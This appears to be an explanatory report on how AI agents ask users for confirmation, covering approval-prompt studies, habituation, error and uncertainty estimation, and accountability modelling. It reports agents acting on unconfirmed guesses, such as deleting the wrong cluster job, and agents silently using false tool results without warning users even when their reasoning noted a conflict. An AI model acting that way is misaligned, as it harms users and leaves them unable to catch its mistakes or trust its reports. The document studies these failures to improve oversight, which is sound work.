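One response is to let people choose. Several of Chen and Gero's participants wanted a chatbot that could switch between asking questions and giving direct help. Since July 2025, ChatGPT has had an optional Study Mode that guides users through a problem step by step. This suits a student who wants to learn, but it would do little for the traveller, who didn't suspect a mistake and so had no reason to turn on a checking mode.

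The other response is to use friction less often. Srinivasan and Thomason force a pause only when a user's trust is high. Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the most effective forcing steps for the small share of cases where they are likely to substantially improve the final decision. To do that, a system would have to predict how a particular person will handle a particular question, taking into account the AI's uncertainty and the person's willingness to think.

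## Do people read the confirmation requests they are shown?

Before an agent buys a ticket or sends an email, it often makes a confirmation request, a friction turn that asks the user to approve or correct a stated item or action. This gives the user a last chance to catch a mistake, but only if they read the request and can tell from it what might be wrong.

Suppose the traveller is planning a trip for next week and asks an agent for a train on Thursday. The agent assumes she means this Thursday, the 12th, but she means the 19th. If it asks "Shall I go on?", she will probably say yes, because nothing in the question conflicts with her plans. If it asks "You said Thursday; should I book Thursday the 12th?", she can see that the date is wrong.

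The second question names the doubtful item. Including the alternative would make it better still, as in "Thursday the 12th or Thursday the 19th?", because she couldn't answer that with an automatic yes. The agent should ask once it has chosen a train but before it pays for a non-refundable ticket.

An agent has to notice that it has guessed before it can name the doubtful item, and noticing may take a trained error detector. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which a user told Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Asking "Shall I cancel your job?" would have hidden the guess, whereas a useful request would have given the job's name and owner.

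### What the request should show

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in deployed products show a raw command on a single line, and some ask only "Allow this action?", so users have to guess what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agent incidents involving files. In 31 of them, the prompt had shown a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

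*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much better people decide when a request includes more information. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless unless the user knows what the file contains.

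Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The researchers assigned 20 people to each version of the request.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
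| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Between the first version and the last, approval of unsafe requests fell by 31 percentage points and approval of legitimate ones by only 6, so people became better at telling the two apart.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence may also have helped, though this is less certain. After statistical adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 points lower than with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory.

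Even with the best version, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. The experiment also favoured careful reading, because sessions lasted about 20 minutes and half the requests were unsafe. Someone who uses an agent all day sees far more requests, and nearly all of them may be safe.

### Habituation

Habituation is the fall in people's response to something as it repeats. Researchers studied habituation to computer security warnings long before LLM agents existed. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) combined brain scans and eye tracking with a three-week field experiment on permission warnings. People heeded the warnings substantially less by the end. The decline was much slower when the warnings changed in appearance, and BYU News, published by the researchers' university, reports that these small changes led people to heed warnings 20% more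 of the time. An earlier experiment, *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017), found the same advantage for varied warnings over a five-day working week.

Hospitals have a similar problem with software that warns doctors about prescriptions. A doctor who overrides an alert is like a user who approves an agent's action despite a reason to stop. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier findings that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* describes a study of two large medical centres in which the override rate for drug-allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

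"Alert fatigue" could mean that clinicians get so many alerts that they can't pick out the useful ones, or that they stop noticing a particular alert after seeing it for months. Ancker and colleagues looked for both problems in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, between 2010 and mid-2013.

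Researchers found that clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per patient visit. If every extra reminder had the same effect, two would roughly halve acceptance. Clinicians were also 10% less likely to accept reminders for every five-percentage-point rise in the share that were repeats about the same patient.

When Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders, clinicians' responses didn't decline over time. In an earlier study they cite, however, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The evidence that the number of reminders affects responses is only correlational, and clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways.

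If an agent's users behave the same way, changing the look of confirmation requests may help for a while, but removing needless requests should help more. Users can more easily miss important questions when an agent asks about every trivial step, which is a reason to consider a higher threshold for asking.

### How deployed agents ask

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on the user's behalf. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI first ran the agent without safeguards on 100 typical tasks and found 13 errors. The user could have reversed eight within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe, and included an email sent to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

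OpenAI trained Operator to ask before completing actions with outside effects, such as purchases and emails. In one sample message, the agent says it has selected all the emails under a particular label and is about to delete them, then asks, "Should I proceed?" The message doesn't include how many emails there are or whether the user could recover them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that permission prompts make clear whether an action can be undone.

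In a test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports 91.0% for a later agent, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate. For the most critical actions, such as payments and changes to who can open a document, the rate was between 99.9% and 100%.

These tests measured whether the agent asked, not whether users read the question. OpenAI also states that confirmations cut the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. If the agent asks 92% of the time, the risk can fall that far only if users catch nearly every mistake they're asked about. If they caught half, the risk would fall by about 46%.

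Operator also has a "watch mode" for sensitive websites, such as email services, which pauses the agent if the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. This can keep the user at the screen without ensuring that they pay attention.

Claude Code originally asked by default before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's earlier article, and 97% according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

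Many users also turn off confirmation requests. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but have switched from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but some of the increase in interruptions would happen anyway, because a user who has turned off approval requests can stop the agent only by interrupting it. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

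Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and did so more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in only 11% it sought approval for an action. Claude classified these reasons itself, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

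### Why a high approval rate is ambiguous

A 97% approval rate may mean that people aren't reading the requests, or that nearly all the requests deserve approval. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are wrong. A careful user who rejects exactly those 30 approves 97% of the requests. So does a careless user who rejects 30 at random, but that user stops only about one of the wrong actions on average.

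Anthropic suggests that many users approve permission requests by reflex, though it acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe. It reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, which shows that people do push back in some situations. However, a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, and a user may reject a plan just to have it revised.

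A rise in approval is equally hard to interpret. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews, approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. Comments on specific lines of code fell from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79.

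Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because reviewers who had learned to trust the agents should still have inspected the code as closely as before. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, since a reviewer who reads every line of better code will also find less to criticise. Improved code is a less likely explanation, however, because approval depended more on a reviewer's experience than on the date, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. The researchers still can't rule out an improvement, because they didn't measure the code's quality directly.

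To tell inattention from justified approval, researchers need to compare how people respond to right and wrong requests, as they do when measuring appropriate reliance. One way is to plant a request that nobody should approve. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

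Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People reject 3% of all permission requests in ordinary use, so testers late in a session treated the dangerous command almost like any other request. The comparison is rough because the two groups differ, but it is much better evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate in ordinary use.

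The testers had less reason to be careful than ordinary users because their own files weren't at risk in the test environment. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its product. Its "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. The company made this mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The article doesn't report how often testers rejected safe commands, which would show whether the few who said no had recognised the danger or were just more cautious.

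### A pop-up for general practitioners

Hallaert, Albrecq and colleagues (2026), in *Unseen but Influential*, tested whether professionals read confirmation requests more carefully when a patient's health is at stake. Ten general practitioners used a prototype of medical records software to work through two written cases each. The software suggested a diagnosis for each case, prepared in advance with GPT-4. In one case, a pop-up reminded the doctor of their responsibility and then asked whether they agreed with the diagnosis. The researchers randomised which case had the pop-up and whether that case came first or second.

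Seven of the 10 doctors changed the suggested diagnosis when they saw the pop-up, and three of those seven also changed it without the pop-up. The remaining three kept the suggested diagnosis in both versions. In interviews afterwards, none of the 10 said they had noticed a difference between the versions.

Hallaert and colleagues report a statistically significant effect (p = 0.0455), but it depends on the four doctors who behaved differently in the two versions. Their test relies on an approximation that is unreliable for such small numbers. An exact test puts the probability of all four differing in the same direction by chance at 0.125, which isn't significant. The doctors' pupils widened more with the pop-up, a possible sign of mental effort, but that difference wasn't significant either.

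The study also didn't assess whether the changes were correct. A general practitioner had reviewed the suggestions beforehand for realism and consistency with normal practice, but some doctors may still have replaced a sound diagnosis with a worse one.

The interviews showed that some doctors accepted a diagnosis they disagreed with, and two tried to reconcile it with their own view afterward. A more noticeable pop-up might not solve this problem, because these doctors had already read the suggestion and doubted it.

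## How well can an agent tell that it is likely to be wrong?

An agent that asked for confirmation only when it was likely to be wrong would interrupt people less often and give them more reason to take each question seriously. To do this, it needs an estimate of how likely its answer is to be wrong. Developers can get this estimate from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, its stated confidence, the agreement among its answers when it is asked the same question several times, or a separate classifier.

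### Ways to get an error estimate

An LLM writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. This takes almost no extra computation, but the developer needs access to the probabilities, and many companies don't provide them. The result also depends on phrasing. "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing but split the probability between them, so each makes the model look less certain of the answer than it is. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) adds that a model can give high probabilities to an invented fact, because the probabilities measure confidence in the text and not its truth.

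The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is, for example on a scale from 0 to 100. This works with any model and adds only a few words to the reply. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the usual failure is overconfidence, and that models tend to give high, round numbers.

A third method is to put the same question to the model several times and see whether the answers agree. Suppose the traveller asks what she will get back if she cancels, and the agent drafts five replies:

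- "You'll get a full refund."
- "All of your money."
- "The whole fare."
- "Nothing."
- "The fare minus a £10 fee."

The first three differ in wording but not in meaning. Semantic entropy measures disagreement in meaning, and *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the steps. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another compares the replies, and software groups two replies together if each implies the other. Here the groups contain three, one and one of the five replies, so their shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With *p* as the share of each group, the entropy is

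*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p* = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.95.

The entropy would be 0 if all five replies agreed and about 1.61 if they all differed, so 0.95 suggests considerable doubt. But generating five replies takes about five times as much compute as generating one. The entropy is also 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, as *Semantic Energy* (2025) illustrates with five wrong answers that share one meaning.

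The method is also harder to apply to actions. Lin and colleagues point out that two different database queries may return the same result, and that a repeated request to a website may return a different result if the site has changed.

Finally, a developer can train a classifier to predict errors from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while writing), using answers that people have marked right or wrong. The accountability head, a classifier attached to a dialogue model, is one example. Running such a classifier takes little compute, but building it requires marked examples and access to the model's internals. It may also fail on new tasks. Lin and colleagues found no test in their collection of 120 papers of whether a classifier trained on factual questions can predict mistaken actions in long tasks.

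| Method | Extra cost per answer | What the developer needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Almost none | Access to the probabilities | High probability for a false statement |
| Stated confidence | A few words | Only the model's text | Overconfidence |
| Repeated answers | One full answer per repeat | Only the model's text | The same mistake every time |
| Trained classifier | Almost none | Model internals and marked examples | Poor results on unfamiliar tasks |

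Some of these scores, such as semantic entropy, aren't probabilities. A common way to convert them is Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, α and β, to a set of marked answers:

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = α*Z* + β

Here *Z* is the raw score and *P* is the estimated probability that the answer is right. The error estimate is 1 − *P*.

### Calibration and discrimination

An error estimate should be well calibrated, but it should also discriminate, so that wrong answers get higher error estimates than right ones.

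The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *n*) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here *n* is the number of answers and *n*_b the number in group *b*. A score of 0 is perfect.

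The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one.

Suppose two agents each answer 100 questions and get 80 right.

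| | Confidence in the 80 right answers | Confidence in the 20 wrong answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Agent B | 95% | 90% | 0.22 | 1 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated but gives every answer the same confidence, so any threshold for asking a question would flag either all its answers or none. Agent B is badly overconfident, yet if it asked a question whenever its confidence was below 93%, it would question every wrong answer and no right ones. A trigger for friction therefore depends on discrimination, which means giving wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. Calibration still helps a designer choose the threshold.

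ECE also depends on how researchers group the answers. If the 90% and 95% answers were in the same group, agent B's ECE would fall to 0.14 without any change in its behaviour.

### What recent models can do

Recent results show that one model can be much better calibrated than another but only slightly better at discrimination. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared the stated confidence of several models. In one set of tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an ECE of 0.059 and Gemini 3.5 Flash had one of 0.222, but their AUROCs were 0.696 and 0.659. The paper also warns that some calibration methods reach an ECE near zero by flattening the scores, which makes the scores more like agent A's.

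In another set of tests, stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, with AUROCs from 0.785 to 0.851 across four models. Comparing ten repeated answers took much more computation, but did slightly better only for Gemini 2.5 Flash and worse for the other three models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the AUROC was 0.749 with repeated answers and 0.851 with stated confidence.

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families. Two methods based on agreement between answers did best overall. Results also depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering, which may explain the difference. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), combining stated confidence with agreement generally separated right answers from wrong ones better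 than either did alone.

A trained estimator may detect likely errors better than a model's stated confidence does. The estimator in *When Words Fall Short* (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.878 on maths problems, compared with 0.686 for the stated confidence of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 0.638 for GPT-5 mini and 0.584 for Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the estimator had an advantage because it was trained on problems from one of the three test collections.

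More capable models don't always give better estimates. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average, and five of the models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and stated a confidence near 25% or above 80% for nearly all its answers.

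The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had the same Brier score to three decimal places (0.103) as Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers rank as the best calibrated. This gives little support to their emphasis on the most accurate model not being the best calibrated. The Brier score also combines calibration and discrimination, so it can't show which of them a model lacks.

Calibration can differ between tasks, even within one model family. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12 for GPT-5.2, among the best in the study, and almost no calibration error when the model reported its highest level of confidence. But in the tests of forecasting real events in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), a version of GPT-5.2 set to reason at length had the worst ECE,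 0.395, although its accuracy was comparable to that of the other models. A developer therefore can't assume that a confidence estimate that is reliable for proofs will also be reliable for other tasks, such as buying train tickets.

### When the user suggests an answer

A user's words can also affect the estimate. In *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) added suggestions such as "I think the answer is x" to 3,900 questions and to 800 forecasts of how a conversation would end. When every suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell by 7 to 20 percentage points on the questions and 21 to 45 points on the forecasts, depending on the model.

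The error estimates worsened less than the answers did. Their Brier scores mostly stayed about the same or improved, and the researchers conclude that such estimates could be used to warn users when their suggestions have caused mistakes.

This conclusion may be too optimistic, because a Brier score can improve without any gain in discrimination. Suppose accuracy falls from 60% to 15%, and an estimator reports the average accuracy for every answer. Its Brier score improves from 0.24 to about 0.13, but it still can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The researchers also refitted the estimator for each share of correct suggestions, so it could adjust to users who were always wrong. A deployed agent wouldn't know how often its users were wrong.

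The clearest distortion involved hesitant users. In the forecasting task, some simulated users said they were "about 20% sure" and were right 20% of the time. Their suggestions made the error estimates slightly worse with all three methods tested, while confident suggestions from users who were usually right improved them. The models' explanations were little help, since only 1.5% mentioned the user's suggestion.

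Sicilia and colleagues propose SyRoUP, a correction that adds terms to Platt scaling for whether the user made a suggestion and how confident they sounded. When simulated users' confidence matched their accuracy, SyRoUP raised the share of variation in correctness that one estimate explained from about −0.6% to 5.0%, which still leaves most errors unpredicted. (A negative figure means the estimate was worse than always predicting the average.) Results were mixed when users' confidence was unreliable.

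### Errors and doubt over many steps

An agent that takes many steps can fail even if each step is very likely to succeed. Lin and colleagues calculate that if each step independently has a 99% chance of success and the agent can't correct mistakes, it completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time, a 50-step task 61% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time.

Steps are rarely independent, so multiplying their probabilities can give the wrong probability for the whole task even when each step's probability is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a single coin toss that decides two steps. If both steps succeed on heads, each has a 50% chance and so does the whole task, but multiplying gives 25%. If one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, multiplying still gives 25%, although the task can never succeed.

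In tests of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in a task. Late overconfidence is a serious weakness in a booking agent, which usually pays or cancels near the end.

Doubt can also disappear between steps. Suppose the booking agent guesses from the price that the ticket is flexible, with 70% confidence, and writes "fare type: flexible" in its notes without recording its uncertainty. In the next step, it looks up the rules for flexible fares and is 99% sure that it has read them correctly. If its error estimate covers only this step, it appears to be 99% sure of an answer that has about a 69% chance of being right.

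Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, try to preserve this doubt by passing on the alternatives along with the guess. In the train example, the note would contain "flexible, 70%" and "advance, 30%", along with the model's internal data about each option. When new evidence arrives, a trained component adjusts the weights. For illustration, if an unusually low price multiplied the odds of an advance fare by four, the weights would go from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.7 and 1.2, or about 37% and 63% when rescaled to add up to 100%. The agent would then change its answer before offering to cancel.

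The researchers tested the method with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, on four collections of questions. In each test, one stage formed an opinion from private evidence, and another received that opinion along with new public evidence. LProp had a higher AUROC than four earlier methods in all eight combinations of model and collection. On yes-or-no questions with Qwen3-8B, for example, it scored 0.796 and the next best method 0.704.

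These results suggest that passing on the alternatives helps, but the tests were much simpler than booking a trip. The method also needs access to a model's internal states, so a developer who can only send text to a commercial model can't use it.

### Doubts that agents don't pass on

An agent's tools can also be wrong, and the agent's confidence in its own reasoning may not reflect that. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* that most methods use uncertainty to decide whether to call a tool but don't deal with errors in the tool's output.

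*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song et al., 2026) tested 14 models with deliberately altered results from three tools: a web search, a second LLM that summarised documents, and a program that ran calculations. For example, a search result might name a former German chancellor as the current one. The study measured how often agents included the false information in their final answers, and how often they did so on items they had answered correctly without the tool.

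| Tool | Used the false result | Used it despite answering correctly without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second LLM | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Calculations | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The last column is stronger evidence of overreliance, because an agent often has good reason to trust a search result over its own memory. The problem also affected more capable models. In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 used the false result about half the time.

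Agents that used a false search result or calculation warned the user in only 4.2% of their answers. Muse Glimmer produced most of these warnings, and without it the figure was 1.5%. Yet some agents had noticed the problem. When two Qwen models used a false calculation, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases and contained the correct number in 73% and 64%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite never warned the user when it used a false search result, though 63% of the available reasoning summaries for those cases mentioned a conflict.

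Two GPT models were exceptions. They mentioned a conflict in no more than 15% of such cases, although the researchers could see only summaries of the models' reasoning, which may have left doubts out.

Yang and colleagues could also detect the doubt inside the models. Classifiers trained on the activations of three models just after a calculation came back separated correct results from altered ones with AUROCs of at least 0.993. Real tool errors may be harder to detect than numbers altered by a fixed formula, but a trigger that uses the reasoning or the activations could still find errors that don't show in the final answer.

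Telling agents to report conflicts did little to stop them from using false results. Across six models, the share of false search results used fell only from 75.4% to 72.0%. Telling agents to check conflicting results with further tool calls lowered that share to 70.0%, and lowered the share of false calculations used from 40.2% to 30.4%. There was almost no loss of accuracy when the tools were right.

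### Confident errors and reassuring silence

A trigger based on an agent's uncertainty will miss the mistakes it makes confidently. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a small Llama model answered each question ten times. For about 12% of its false answers, all ten replies were identical, so semantic entropy would have been zero. *HACK* (2025) tested two settings for the randomness of a model's replies and also found confident false answers at both, with more at the less random setting.

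*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) notes a known limit of semantic entropy, which is that the researchers who developed it treated confidently wrong answers as a separate problem. The paper's own results are slightly more hopeful. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, the model had given the correct answer a probability of at least 20% in between 16% and 47% of its false answers. A better detector might find some of those errors, but the other false answers would be harder to detect.

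The errors a detector misses matter mainly because users may take the absence of a question as a sign that an answer is safe, and so check it less carefully than they did before. In an example with invented numbers, an agent gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and users catch 30 of the mistakes unaided. With a detector, they catch 70% of the mistakes it flags but only 10% of those it misses.

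| | Mistakes flagged | Caught after a flag | Caught without a flag | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No friction | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Better detector | 60 | 42 | 4 | 46 |
| Weaker detector | 20 | 14 | 8 | 22 |

Users catch 16 more mistakes with the better detector than with no friction, but eight fewer with the weaker one, even though each of its questions is useful. If a detector flags *f* of the 100 mistakes, users catch 70% of those and 10% of the rest, for a total of 10 + 0.6*f*. It must therefore flag at least 34 mistakes to do better than no friction.

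Recent AUROCs fall on both sides of that break-even point. Suppose the confidence scores for right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, and the agent questions 10% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.70, it would flag about 29 of the 100 mistakes, and users would catch about 27 in total. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would flag about 57, and users would catch about 44. The agent with an AUROC of 0.70 could pass the break-even point by questioning slightly more answers, but it would also interrupt more users whose answers were right.

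Fact-checking labels provide some evidence that the absence of a warning can reassure people. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) describes an experiment in which labels made people less likely to believe or share the false headlines that carried them, but more likely to believe or share false headlines without a label. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) attributes this "implied truth effect" to people assuming that unlabeled content has passed a check.

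Warnings can also have the opposite effect. The earlier paper reports that general warnings made people doubt true news too, and Collins and colleagues found a similar spillover with friction in LLMs. A vague warning may make people wary of everything, while specific labels may suggest that someone has checked each item. A friction turn about a particular detail is more like a specific label, so it may be more likely to make users trust whatever the agent doesn't question.

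In the medical experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, people agreed with AI answers that expressed no doubt slightly more often when other answers had expressed impersonal doubt (84.7%) than when none had (80.9%). The difference could be due to chance, but it's in the direction you would expect if people found the absence of doubt reassuring.

Whether the weaker detector helps depends on the size of this effect. If silence reduced the share of unflagged mistakes that users caught from 30% to 26%, instead of to 10%, users would catch about 35 mistakes instead of 30 even with the weaker detector. The hypothetical fall to 10% is much larger than the difference in the medical experiment, although agreeing with an answer isn't the same as failing to catch a mistake.

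In the headline experiment, labeling some verified headlines as true reduced the implied truth effect, which also suggests a remedy. An agent could tell users which details it has checked. If it wrote "I've checked the refund rules, but not your fare type", the traveller would know that nobody had confirmed her ticket was flexible, even if the agent was fully confident that it was.

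## How does accountability modelling turn an error estimate into a question?

An agent can tell a user "I've checked the refund rules, but not your fare type" only if it can identify which detail is in doubt. A single error estimate for the whole answer doesn't show this. *Know Your Mistakes* (Dey, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes accountability modelling, a method that gives a separate error estimate for each detail of a user's request.

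Accountability modelling aims to prevent overreliance by adding a small classifier, the accountability head, to an LLM that books hotels, restaurants and trains. The head estimates whether the user has specified each detail that the agent could record. If an estimate conflicts with the agent's record, the agent can correct the record or ask the user.

### What the agent records

A booking agent keeps a record of what the user wants, called the dialogue state, which consists of slots, such as the type of attraction, and their values. If a user asks for a park in the centre of town, the state should be "attraction-type: park, attraction-area: centre". The agent works out the state again after every user message, a task called dialogue state tracking. It then uses the state to search for places or make a booking, so a mistake in the state can lead to the wrong booking.

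The agent can make three kinds of mistake.

| Error | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | Records a slot the user hasn't specified | The user wants a moderately priced place to stay, and the agent also records an expensive restaurant |
| False negative | Leaves out a slot the user has specified | The agent records "park" but not "centre" |
| Value error | Records the right slot with the wrong value | The agent records "north" instead of "centre" |

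Researchers usually score dialogue state tracking by joint goal accuracy (JGA), the share of turns in which the whole state exactly matches the correct one. JGA is strict because one wrong slot makes the whole turn wrong, and an error can persist. If an agent misses the area in the second of seven turns and never adds it, it gets six turns wrong and has a JGA of about 14%. Dey and colleagues therefore also report slot F1, which gives credit for individual slots. In their tests, one model had a JGA of 64% and a slot F1 of 95%.

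### Why a missing slot has no score

When an LLM writes the dialogue state as text, a developer can use its token probabilities. *Confidence Estimation for LLM-Based Dialogue State Tracking* (Sun, Dey and colleagues, 2024) uses them to score each pair of slot and value. One method multiplies the probability of the slot's name by the probability of its value. If the model gives "attraction-type" a probability of 0.95 and "park" a probability of 0.90, the pair scores about 0.86.

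Confidence scores for the tokens a model writes can reveal a false positive, because a detail the user never mentioned may get a low score, but they can't reveal a false negative, because a slot the model left out has no tokens to score. For example, if a user asks for a park in a particular area and the agent records only "attraction-type: park", it may be almost certain of every word and still recommend a park on the wrong side of town.

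A developer could insert a missing slot and have the LLM score it, but would have to do this for every missing slot and choose a value to test each time. Older systems avoided this by using a classifier to decide which slots were present before filling in their values. According to Dey and colleagues, those systems are hard to extend into a complete agent that also writes replies. The accountability head gives an LLM the same kind of classifier and scores every slot at once.

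### How the head learns

As an LLM reads a conversation, it turns the text into lists of numbers. The head uses the list for the last token before the model starts writing the state. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three models in the study, this list has 4,096 numbers. The head combines them into one score per slot, and the sigmoid function turns each score *z* into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*)

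For example, a score of 1.45 becomes a probability of 0.81. MultiWOZ, the collection of booking conversations that İnan and colleagues also used, has 30 slots, so the head adds about 123,000 weights to a model with 8 billion.

The researchers trained the LLM and the head together on conversations labeled with the correct states. Training reduces a combined loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is:

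L = L_LM + λ · L_BCE

L_LM is the usual loss for generating text, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens of the correct state. L_BCE is the binary cross-entropy, which measures the head's errors:

L_BCE = −(1/|*S*|) Σ [*y*ₛ log *p*ₛ + (1 − *y*ₛ) log(1 − *p*ₛ)]

Here *S* is the set of slots, *p*ₛ is the head's probability for slot *s*, and *y*ₛ is 1 if the slot belongs in the correct state and 0 if it doesn't. The paper prints the last part as 1 − log *p*ₛ, which is evidently a misprint. If the user has specified an area, a probability of 0.81 for the area slot adds 0.21 to the sum, and a probability of 0.05 adds 3.00. If the user hasn't specified one, a probability of 0.81 adds 1.66.

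The weight λ sets how much the head's errors count. In tests with Llama, JGA rose from 64.34% with λ at 0 to 67.13% at 0.25, then fell to 65.25% at 1. Dey and colleagues explain that too much weight on the head interferes with writing the state. They chose 0.25 because it also did best on separate validation data.

### From a probability to a correction

Once the agent has written a state, it compares the state with the head's probabilities in two steps:

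1. For each slot in the state, it deletes the slot if the probability is below a removal threshold.
2. For each slot not in the state, it adds the slot if the probability is at or above an addition threshold. It does this by writing the slot's name at the end of the state and letting the LLM fill in the value.

With the thresholds that worked best on the MultiWOZ validation data, the agent deletes a detail only if the head's estimated probability that the user specified it is below 0.1, and adds a missing detail if that probability is at least 0.5.

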